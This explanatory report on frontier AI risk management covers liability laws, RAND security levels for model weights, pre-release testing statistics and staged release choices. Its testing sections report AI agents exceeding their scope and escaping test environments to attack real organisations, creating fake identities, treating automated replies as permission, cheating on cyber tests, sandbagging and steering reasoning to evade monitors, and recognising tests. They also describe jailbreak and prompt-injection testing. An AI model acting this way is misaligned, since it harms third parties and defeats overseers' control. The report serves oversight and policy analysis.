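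The company must also apply a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to reveal its full abilities, and people who find ways around safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. In the worked example, a developer could satisfy the wording with a margin of $1 million or $6 million on its $10 million tolerance, provided it could justify the choice. Regulators can question that justification, which makes the Code more demanding than a policy that only the company interprets.

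California's law, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on the largest developers of frontier models. Each developer must publish a framework that explains the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk and how it will reduce that risk. The developer must also follow the framework, report serious safety incidents, and avoid false statements about the risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

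California's law requires companies to consider catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's dollar figure for severe harm is more than a hundred times higher. California's thresholds don't limit how likely such an incident may be, so a company could accept a 1% yearly chance or a 0.001% chance and describe either in its framework.

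California's definition of harm counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If criminals closely direct the flaw-finding model during the hospital attacks, the 200 deaths may not count. A developer should therefore treat the law as a minimum and not use its definition to set a tolerance for misuse.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so breaking a promise made under it is not in itself illegal.

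Laws that require companies to follow their own published policies can make limits harder to ignore, because a developer that exceeds its threshold risks a penalty as well as criticism. They also give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague threshold is hard to breach. Under California's law, a developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

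A company may also address legal requirements in a document separate from its own policy. Anthropic says it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that differ from its policy, including requirements that use California's definition of catastrophic risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

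OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. Separate documents can let a company address more risks. They could also leave its strictest promises, such as halting development at the Critical level, outside the text that regulators enforce. A company that wants outsiders to rely on such a promise should repeat it in that text.

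## Protecting model weights as a condition of release

In the worked example, theft of the weights accounted for more than nine-tenths of the expected harm, and cancelling the release didn't bring the risk within tolerance. A developer therefore needs a condition on security as well as on release. It also needs a way to describe how good its security is, because "strong security" could mean keeping out an amateur or a foreign intelligence service.

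### RAND's five security levels

Sella Nevo and colleagues proposed a scale of security levels (SLs) in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation, after interviewing about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level describes the strongest attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
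| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Logins that need more than a password; a record of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; physical security keys; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; attacks by an elite outside test team |
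| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; "confidential computing", which protects the weights while chips are using them |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; very few trusted hardware suppliers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The same country can appear at both SL4 and SL5, because a leading state can run more than a hundred standard operations a year but only a few top-priority ones. The level a developer needs therefore depends on how badly a state wants its model.

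The hardware limit at SL4 works because frontier models are large. If only one megabyte a second can leave the storage system, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte model, which gives the developer time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights or copy a model's abilities, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Strong defences against one method don't make up for weak defences against another. An attacker who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server can bypass all the other measures.

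The levels are imprecise because "probably stop" has no number attached. A system that stops 99% of attempts still has about a 5% chance of losing its weights in a year with five attempts. A developer that sets a numerical limit on the risk of theft would need experts to estimate that risk at its security level. Experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and said that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

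### Matching the level to the model

RAND does not specify which models need which security level. When Anthropic introduced version 3 of its policy, it described its original approach as a set of if-then commitments that tied stricter safeguards against misuse and theft to capability thresholds.

Version 3.4 uses RAND's scale in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for a model that could help a science graduate make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon, and for one that crosses the automated research threshold.

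SL4 seems too low for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the weights wouldn't make even groups backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But a state would probably make such a model a top-priority target, and only SL5 covers top-priority operations. Anthropic does say developers should match their security to the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime, which could point to SL5 in practice.

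In its own plan for such a model, Anthropic promises to complete ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers, and to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, but it doesn't promise either level. Anthropic's thresholds don't cover cyberattacks, so the developer of the flaw-finding model would have to start from the chance of theft it can tolerate (1.6% a year in the worked example) and ask security experts what would keep the chance that low.

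Tying expensive security to a capability threshold also gives a company a reason to deny that its model has crossed it. GovAI reports that this incentive was one justification for dropping the stricter rules in Anthropic's earlier policy. A better remedy, which RAND suggests, would be for developers to apply strong security to any potentially risky model that nobody has assessed yet, so that delaying the assessment wouldn't save the company money.

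### Employees and other insiders

RAND's experts generally agreed that people inside the organisation are a significant source of risk. Measures against insiders also help against outsiders who steal an employee's password or take over a laptop.

For models past the automated research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even malicious insiders with the highest level of access from significantly increasing their ability to cause a catastrophe. The controls should cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Including the CEO is sensible because anyone who can override every control is an obvious target for blackmail. Insiders need separate treatment because they may have tools with fewer restrictions than the public products and may be able to alter the model. The security standard Anthropic applies to its current models is looser and, since May 2025, has excluded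 sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers.

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. NDTV reports no evidence for this figure. Coxon wants mandatory background checks and perhaps restrictions on hiring foreign nationals. Background checks could catch some planted candidates, but they do little about an employee who is bribed or threatened after being hired. Limiting what any one person can do protects against both.

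A company can limit the number of people with access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights couldn't be secure unless a company cut this number to perhaps a few dozen or fewer. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers run experiments without reading the full weights could reduce the conflict between security and research by letting many more people work with the model.

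AI agents can also act as insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, describes an agent that an Anthropic employee ran on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent launched other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. The company discovered the unmonitored agents only because of the deletion, and an agent that quietly copied files might have gone unnoticed for longer.

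### Holding a model and offering it are separate decisions

A thief can steal weights as soon as they exist. RAND's measures therefore cover training, research and internal use as well as public services and copies that customers run themselves. Some measures for the higher security levels may take years to put in place, so a developer should assess before training whether it could protect the model it expects to produce.

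The decision to train or hold a model depends on whether the developer can protect the weights from theft. The decision to offer it to customers also depends on whether the developer can prevent them from seriously misusing it. A company with excellent security but weak refusals might reasonably hold a model without selling access to it, while one with strong refusals but poor security shouldn't hold the model at all.

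The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic will use only internally. A release threshold would never apply to this model, even though its weights may be among the company's most valuable.

A developer can also release the same weights in two ways. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has classifiers that block more requests, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. Someone who stole the weights from a computer running Fable 5 would have Mythos 5 without its safeguards. Anthropic therefore has to protect every copy of the weights as if it were Mythos 5.

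In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI follows the same reasoning in requiring safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

Offering a model as a service can make its weights harder to protect. A popular service needs copies of the weights on many computers, often in several data centres, and those computers have to stay connected to the internet. A developer should therefore re-estimate the chance of theft before a wide release, using the number of copies the service will need.

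### What developers claim, and who has checked

Anthropic's current ASL-3 protections aim to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, they don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown flaws. The protections roughly match SL3 on RAND's scale, without its protection against the most capable insiders. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop the attackers that ASL-3 doesn't cover.

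The company lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and hardware security keys. It has removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without identifying which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it leaves the public unable to judge how well the controls work.

Less is public about what other developers have achieved. A speaker in the undated talk *Security* estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but said that none of this was publicly stated. OpenAI's pause of internal work on Astra in August 2026 suggests that the company treats security as a condition of holding a strong model, but doesn't show which attackers its stricter requirements would stop. Anthropic's statement about all frontier developers would also apply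 to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It is a competitor's judgement, although it is consistent with RAND's pessimism about top-priority state attacks.

Outside checks have mostly covered subjects other than weight security. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed one part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed, but that system is separate from the one that protects the weights. Anthropic's policy also requires a third-party review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so, according to thezvi.

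In a useful outside check, a skilled team would have time and money to try to steal a harmless file that is as large as the weights and kept in the same storage system. The team could publish the level of attack it tested and whether it succeeded, but keep the method secret until the developer had fixed the weakness.

### When a determined state could still get in

If a developer concludes that it can protect its model weights from criminals but not from a state that makes stealing them a priority, it could cancel or delay the release, keep fewer copies of the weights, or accept the risk and say so.

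The only way to remove the risk that someone will steal a model's weights is not to train the model or to delete every copy. The reason to do so is that theft is permanent and would harm people who never agreed to the risk. However, defenders would lose the model while less careful companies continue, which is Anthropic's main reason for refusing to promise a pause. That objection is weakest when the developer is well ahead of its competitors, because a thief then has no comparable model to steal elsewhere. Anthropic's policy requires a delay in one such case.

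A delay gives up less than stopping and allows the developer time to build defences. In the worked example, delaying the model for a year avoids all $27 million of expected harm. On those figures alone, the delay is worthwhile unless a year's use would have been worth more than $27 million to outsiders.

Attackers also improve during a delay. Anthropic expects protection to become harder as it adds computing from more providers and as AI improves faster than defences do. It also expects its own measures against distillation to make theft relatively more attractive. A delay therefore needs a specific end point, such as when isolated storage is working and outside testers have tried and failed to extract the weights. Otherwise the developer may wait a year and then face stronger attackers without having improved its defences.

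Keeping fewer copies of the weights is often the easiest first step. Suppose a developer keeps them at ten sites, each with an independent 0.5% yearly chance of theft. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 5%. With three sites it falls to about 1.5%, just within the 1.6% limit in the worked example. Fewer sites leave less computing capacity for customers and researchers, so the developer might serve a weaker model widely and keep the strongest at a few sites. The calculation fails if one administrator can reach every site or if all the sites run the same flawed software, because one successful attack then exposes every copy.

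Anthropic's present position is close to accepting the gap in weight security and disclosing it. Disclosure doesn't stop theft, but it lets governments and likely victims prepare, and it is better than implying that the weights are safe. This approach also lets the company continue its safety research and supply defenders.

Acceptance also has to fit the developer's own limits. If the estimated chance of theft is 5% and the developer's tolerance allows only 1.6%, a board that accepts the gap breaches that tolerance. If the estimate is within the limit, the board can accept the gap for a fixed period and name the capability level at which its acceptance ends. If the estimate is over the limit, the developer should first reduce the number of copies, then delay or stop if that isn't enough.

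### Whether one company's security makes a difference

Strict security at one company may achieve little if its rivals' weights are easier to steal. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, each with a 5% yearly chance of theft. The chance that a thief gets at least one of them in a year is about 23%. If one developer makes its weights impossible to steal, that chance falls only to about 19%, and it may not fall at all if thieves turn to the other four.

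Downloadable models strengthen this argument because they reduce the incentive to steal a similar model. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot says its Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but outperformed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

However, the drop of four percentage points still prevents about $20 million of expected harm a year, if a theft causes $500 million of harm, as in the worked example, and further thefts add none. If all five developers used the same excuse, the combined chance of theft would stay at 23%, but it would fall to about 5% if each cut its own chance to 1%.

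The argument also depends on the models being equally capable. A developer with the strongest model can't justify its own security by pointing to weaker security elsewhere, because a thief can't get the same abilities from a rival. Kimi K3 reduces the extra harm from stealing models that are no more capable, but does much less to reduce the harm from stealing a better one.

Strict security can put a careful company at a disadvantage, since storing model weights in isolation and keeping fewer copies slows its research and limits its sales. A rule that applied to every frontier developer would remove most of that disadvantage. Anthropic favours having third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Each company could act against theft before such a rule exists, because it doesn't need its rivals' agreement to delete spare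 copies or require a second person's approval for access.

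## Testing a model before release

Even a developer that can protect its weights needs to know how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards on its service work. In the worked example, these unknowns were u, the amount the model adds to an attack's chance of success, and s, the chance that safeguards fail to stop an attempt. Tests give evidence about both. The developer can sensibly start by measuring the model's ability with safeguards off, then have skilled attackers try to get past the safeguards, check whether the model stays within its instructions, let outsiders test it, and compare the results with the limit.

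### Ability with the safeguards off

Testers switch off the classifiers and use a version of the model that refuses less, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. This test matters most if someone may steal the weights, since a thief can remove the refusals and won't run the developer's classifiers. In the worked example, most of the expected harm came from theft, and that part of the formula includes u but not s. If testers measure only half of the model's real ability to help attackers, they will therefore also halve the estimated harm from theft. The same reasoning applies to published weights.

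The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, runs such tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In one range, "The Last Ones", an attacker takes over a corporate network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

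AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement could be luck, because with so few attempts, the newer of two equally able versions would succeed at least three more times than the older about one time in eight. The newer version also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that range before. A developer should therefore test the version it plans to release rather than rely on results from an earlier one.

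The range "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI later built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

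Twelve successes out of 12 are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into this network at least three times in four. They are weaker evidence that it could do the same to a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security team was responding to the attack, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections, and a setup error let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI intended. The testing company Irregular used real software and hardware instead. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. A capability threshold that depends on one range could therefore lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate a model.

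Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it poor instructions, too few tools or too little computing power, a problem known as weak elicitation. For one set of tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and says this understates what the models can do. On its ranges it allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Attackers don't have to keep to a tester's budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a criminal gang could easily afford ten times as much. A developer should raise the budget until the score stops improving, or treat the score as a minimum and add a safety margin.

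A score can be too high if the model saw the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. OpenAI was worried about this kind of contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its lead didn't depend on remembering old answers.

Cheating makes scores harder to interpret. AISI counts a model as cheating if it takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried this at least sometimes in cyber tests, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Counting a cheat as a success may overstate the skill the test was meant to measure, but throwing it out may understate the danger, because criminals don't care whether a model follows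 a tester's rules. Testers should report one score that counts cheats as successes and another that leaves them out.

### Safeguards against skilled attackers

Testers then switch the safeguards back on and try to get harmful help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of the model's refusals. One used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to get past earlier models' refusals. Half the prompts came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which helps show whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks.

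In the other test, attackers could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. When attackers have n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a better guide to misuse because a criminal who is refused once can try again.

A persistent attacker can succeed even against a model that rarely fails. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

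Both tests covered only the model's refusals, so the developer also needs to test the model together with its classifiers and account monitoring before release. It has to repeat these tests for each new model. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting some attacks and adjusted their refusals in response.

### What a clean result proves

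Suppose testers run n trials and see no failures. If the model has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and no trial affects another, the chance of this clean result is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set this chance to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. This gives:

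**p ≈ 3/n**

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |

(The first row uses the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few trials.) If the real rate were higher than the bound, testers would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the real rate is lower than the bound. A single failure in 1,000 trials raises the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

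The number of trials can exaggerate the amount of evidence. If testers write 20 prompts and run each one 50 times, they have 1,000 trials but may have learned little more than they would from 20 independent trials. The bound would then be about 14%, not 0.3%. If they find a failure, train the model to avoid it and run the same prompts again, a clean second result mainly shows that the model has learned to handle those prompts, so they need to test it on new ones.

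Attackers who adapt break the assumption of a constant failure rate. A model might resist 999 out of 1,000 styles of attack but always fail against the remaining one. Testers who choose a style at random in each of 1,000 trials have a 37% chance of never choosing the one that works. Their bound of 0.3% would then be correct for attackers who also choose at random, because the model's real failure rate against them is 0.1%. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can search for the weak style and tell others about it, and the model's failure rate against attackers who use only that style is 100%.

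This search can be automatic. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which get past safeguards on many different requests, even in the best-defended systems. Setting a minimum for the effort needed to break the safeguards is therefore more useful than setting a failure rate alone. The release threshold in the first table sets such a minimum by requiring skilled testers to fail for two weeks. Testers should use automated attacks as well as manual ones, and the developer should assume that some real attackers will keep trying for more than two weeks.

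### Whether the model stays within its instructions

A model can also cause harm when its user has no bad intentions. A security firm might ask it to test one network, and the model might attack another company's software to get in.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results in September 2026. The model worked in a simulation with no access to real systems, and AISI switched off its cyber classifiers. Astra completed a supply chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities to deceive simulated developers.

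Unclear limits were part of the problem. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, the behaviour became much less common, but didn't disappear, when AISI rewrote the instructions so that anything not listed was out of scope. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A customer could create the same problem by setting up an agent to approve its own requests.

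In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of results can be correct because the tests put the models in different situations. AISI's finding shows that Astra's 0% doesn't carry over to every task, and OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

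OpenAI reported an out-of-scope rate of 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber, against a comparison figure of 5.51%. OpenAI measured these rates itself, so they need the same kind of outside check that Astra's 0% received. Even if 0.07% is right and applies to each task, a customer who ran 1,000 independent tasks would have about an even chance of at least one violation. That may be acceptable if the violation is a harmless search outside the agreed network, but not if it is a break-in at a hospital. A limit on out-of-scope actions should therefore specify their severity as well as their frequency.

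### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real customer. It might deliberately do badly, which testers call sandbagging, and so appear below a capability threshold. It might also follow its instructions more carefully than usual.

OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without the monitors noticing. A monitor's failure to detect sandbagging is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, though the finding doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning, which Astra can control better than GPT-5.6 Sol can. In one test, Astra changed its reasoning as instructed in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

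AISI considers Astra's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its September trial, because it could have biased the result in either direction. Astra might have held back because it suspected that someone was watching, or it might have attacked more freely because it believed nobody would get hurt. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes justified an out-of-scope action as harmless. The 29.2% figure is therefore a reliable measure of what happened in the simulation but not a reliable forecast for real networks.

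GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. From this, thezvi infers that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes further than the evidence, which shows only that the signs have become more common. Still, a developer can't assume that models will stop recognising tests as they improve.

Tests based on ordinary work give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented company with an obvious target does. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of its Codex coding agent, and monitors flagged roughly half as many serious problems for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary work also contains fewer opportunities for serious harm, so these tests can't replace deliberately difficult ones. Keeping a model from recognizing a test environment is difficult. In April 2026 AISI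 reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite measures to prevent this.

### Tests that put other people at risk

A test run with safeguards off can cause the kind of harm it is supposed to measure. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later found that the agents were running on its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, during an internal test. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests so that it could measure their cyber abilities. The agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. OpenAI later paused some of its training and tightened its controls.

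Outside testers have had similar failures. On 28 July, AISI was comparing seven models on two test ranges over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI counted 19 such actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them.

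The design of the test contributed to the incident. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers to measure its underlying ability. According to OpenAI, AISI told the agents which networks they could attack but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. Separately, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems because a test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet.

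A developer therefore needs a condition for starting a test as well as one for releasing the model. It could put copies of the necessary tools inside an isolated network and give the people watching the agents the power to stop a run immediately. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. Isolation makes the test less realistic, so the score may be too low. The developer can allow for a low score with a safety margin, but it can't undo a break-in at another company.

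### Testing by outsiders

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a launch to go ahead, and they may try attacks that the developer didn't think of. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and uses a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI found two new flaws that could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites.

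CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A tester who checked each protection separately might have missed this attack. CAISI had early access to the product but carried out the attack on the released version. Outside testing can inform a release decision only if it begins early enough for a bad result to delay the launch.

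The US government now has a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models' hacking abilities before release. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and an official said the White House had completed the framework by its deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Talks on the next steps were under way as of 4 August.

The scheme lets developers have their models tested by a government that knows more than they do about foreign attackers. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away. The tests also concentrate on offensive ability. A model that scores high could still be reasonable to release with strong safeguards, so a developer needs separate evidence about those safeguards and about whether the model stays within its instructions.

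Outside testers need access to a version without the usual safeguards for the first test. Each tester with access becomes another target for thieves, as the attacks on METR showed. The developer can reduce this risk by having testers work on its own isolated computers, but they should still be able to choose their methods and publish their conclusions.

### Comparing the results with the limit

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* separates risk analysis, which estimates likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, which compares the findings with criteria set earlier. Keeping the two steps separate makes it harder for a developer to adjust the criteria after seeing the findings.

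Some limits are yes-or-no tests. In July 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical for cyber ability. The model could find flaws and pieces of exploits, but it couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without help. Others leave more room for judgement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and accurately describing its work, and OpenAI dropped the planned release. A numerical bar would let outsiders see how far the model fell short.

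In the worked example, the developer could meet its $10 million tolerance by reducing expected harm from theft to $8 million and keeping the safeguards' failure rate at 2%. If none of 150 varied, independent attempts gets past the safeguards, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2% and the total expected harm just meets the tolerance.

Now suppose that 3 of the 150 attempts succeed. The observed rate is also 2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 5%. At that rate misuse would add $5 million, bringing the total to $13 million. A developer that had agreed to use the observed rate could release the model, while one that had agreed to use the upper bound would have to improve the safeguards first. Before testing begins, the board should choose which of the two to use.

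The developer should also decide how many times the team may repeat a test. If an unsafe model has a one in five chance of passing, a team that tests it five times has about a two in three chance of at least one pass. After a failed test, the developer should change the model or its safeguards, use fresh prompts for the next test, and report every attempt to the people who decide on release.

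## Deciding which capabilities to offer and to whom

A model that fails the test for one form of release may still pass it for another. In the first example of the flaw-finding model, giving access only to vetted security teams added one-twentieth as much risk as unrestricted public access. A developer can choose who gets a model and which of its abilities each group can use. Most customers of a general-purpose model never ask for an exploit, so they lose little if the developer blocks exploits.

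### What a developer can take back

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can withdraw | What it can't get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | The model itself | Copies that thieves have taken |
| Named partners | A few organisations it has chosen | Each partner's access | Flaws and exploits the partners have found |
| Vetted users | Anyone who applies and passes its checks | Each account, once it notices a problem | Whatever a dishonest user or a thief obtained first |
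| General service with some abilities blocked | The public | Further abilities, or the whole service | Answers that users have saved |
| Full service | The public | Any ability, for everyone at once | Attack code that criminals already have |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone, including people it has banned | Its own hosted copy and future versions | The model |

The order is only rough, because the risk depends on what the system can do as well as how many people use it. A public service that reliably refuses to write attack code may add less risk than an unrestricted version offered to 5,000 vetted users. If people can easily get around the refusals, the version for vetted users may be safer.

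A developer can widen access at any time, but narrowing it is harder. Even with a hosted service, customers who rely on it will object, as Justicz did. A developer that doubts its own risk estimate should therefore start with a narrower release than the estimate would allow, although some defenders will then have to wait for access.

Defenders can benefit from a model while the developer keeps it in-house. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber on its own systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). In controlled tests, agents running GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched software and tightened its network restrictions.

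OpenAI also searched other people's software for flaws on their behalf. Its search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. That is about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. At this price, a developer could offer such searches to many teams that maintain essential software without giving any of them the model. But the developer then chooses whose software to check first, and until the maintainers fix the flaws, it holds a stock of working exploits that thieves would also want.

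### Five releases in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted their strongest cyber abilities in 2026, but they did so in different ways.

| Model | What the public got | What selected users got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Nothing | The model, for defensive security work |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with classifiers that block more requests | Mythos 5, which has the same weights |
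| GPT-6 Astra | The model without its full cyber abilities | The full cyber abilities, for a small group of testers |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Nothing | The model, for some approved security customers first and the rest later |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Nothing at first | The model, for vetted security experts |

Anthropic gave only organisations it had chosen access to Mythos Preview, according to Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. This was a simple way to limit misuse, but it also excluded people who wanted the model for ordinary programming or research. Anthropic later solved this by offering the same weights as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the public could use Fable 5 for everyday work.

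This arrangement depends heavily on the classifiers, because anyone who gets around them on Fable 5 effectively has access to Mythos 5. Classifiers also mistakenly block some legitimate work.

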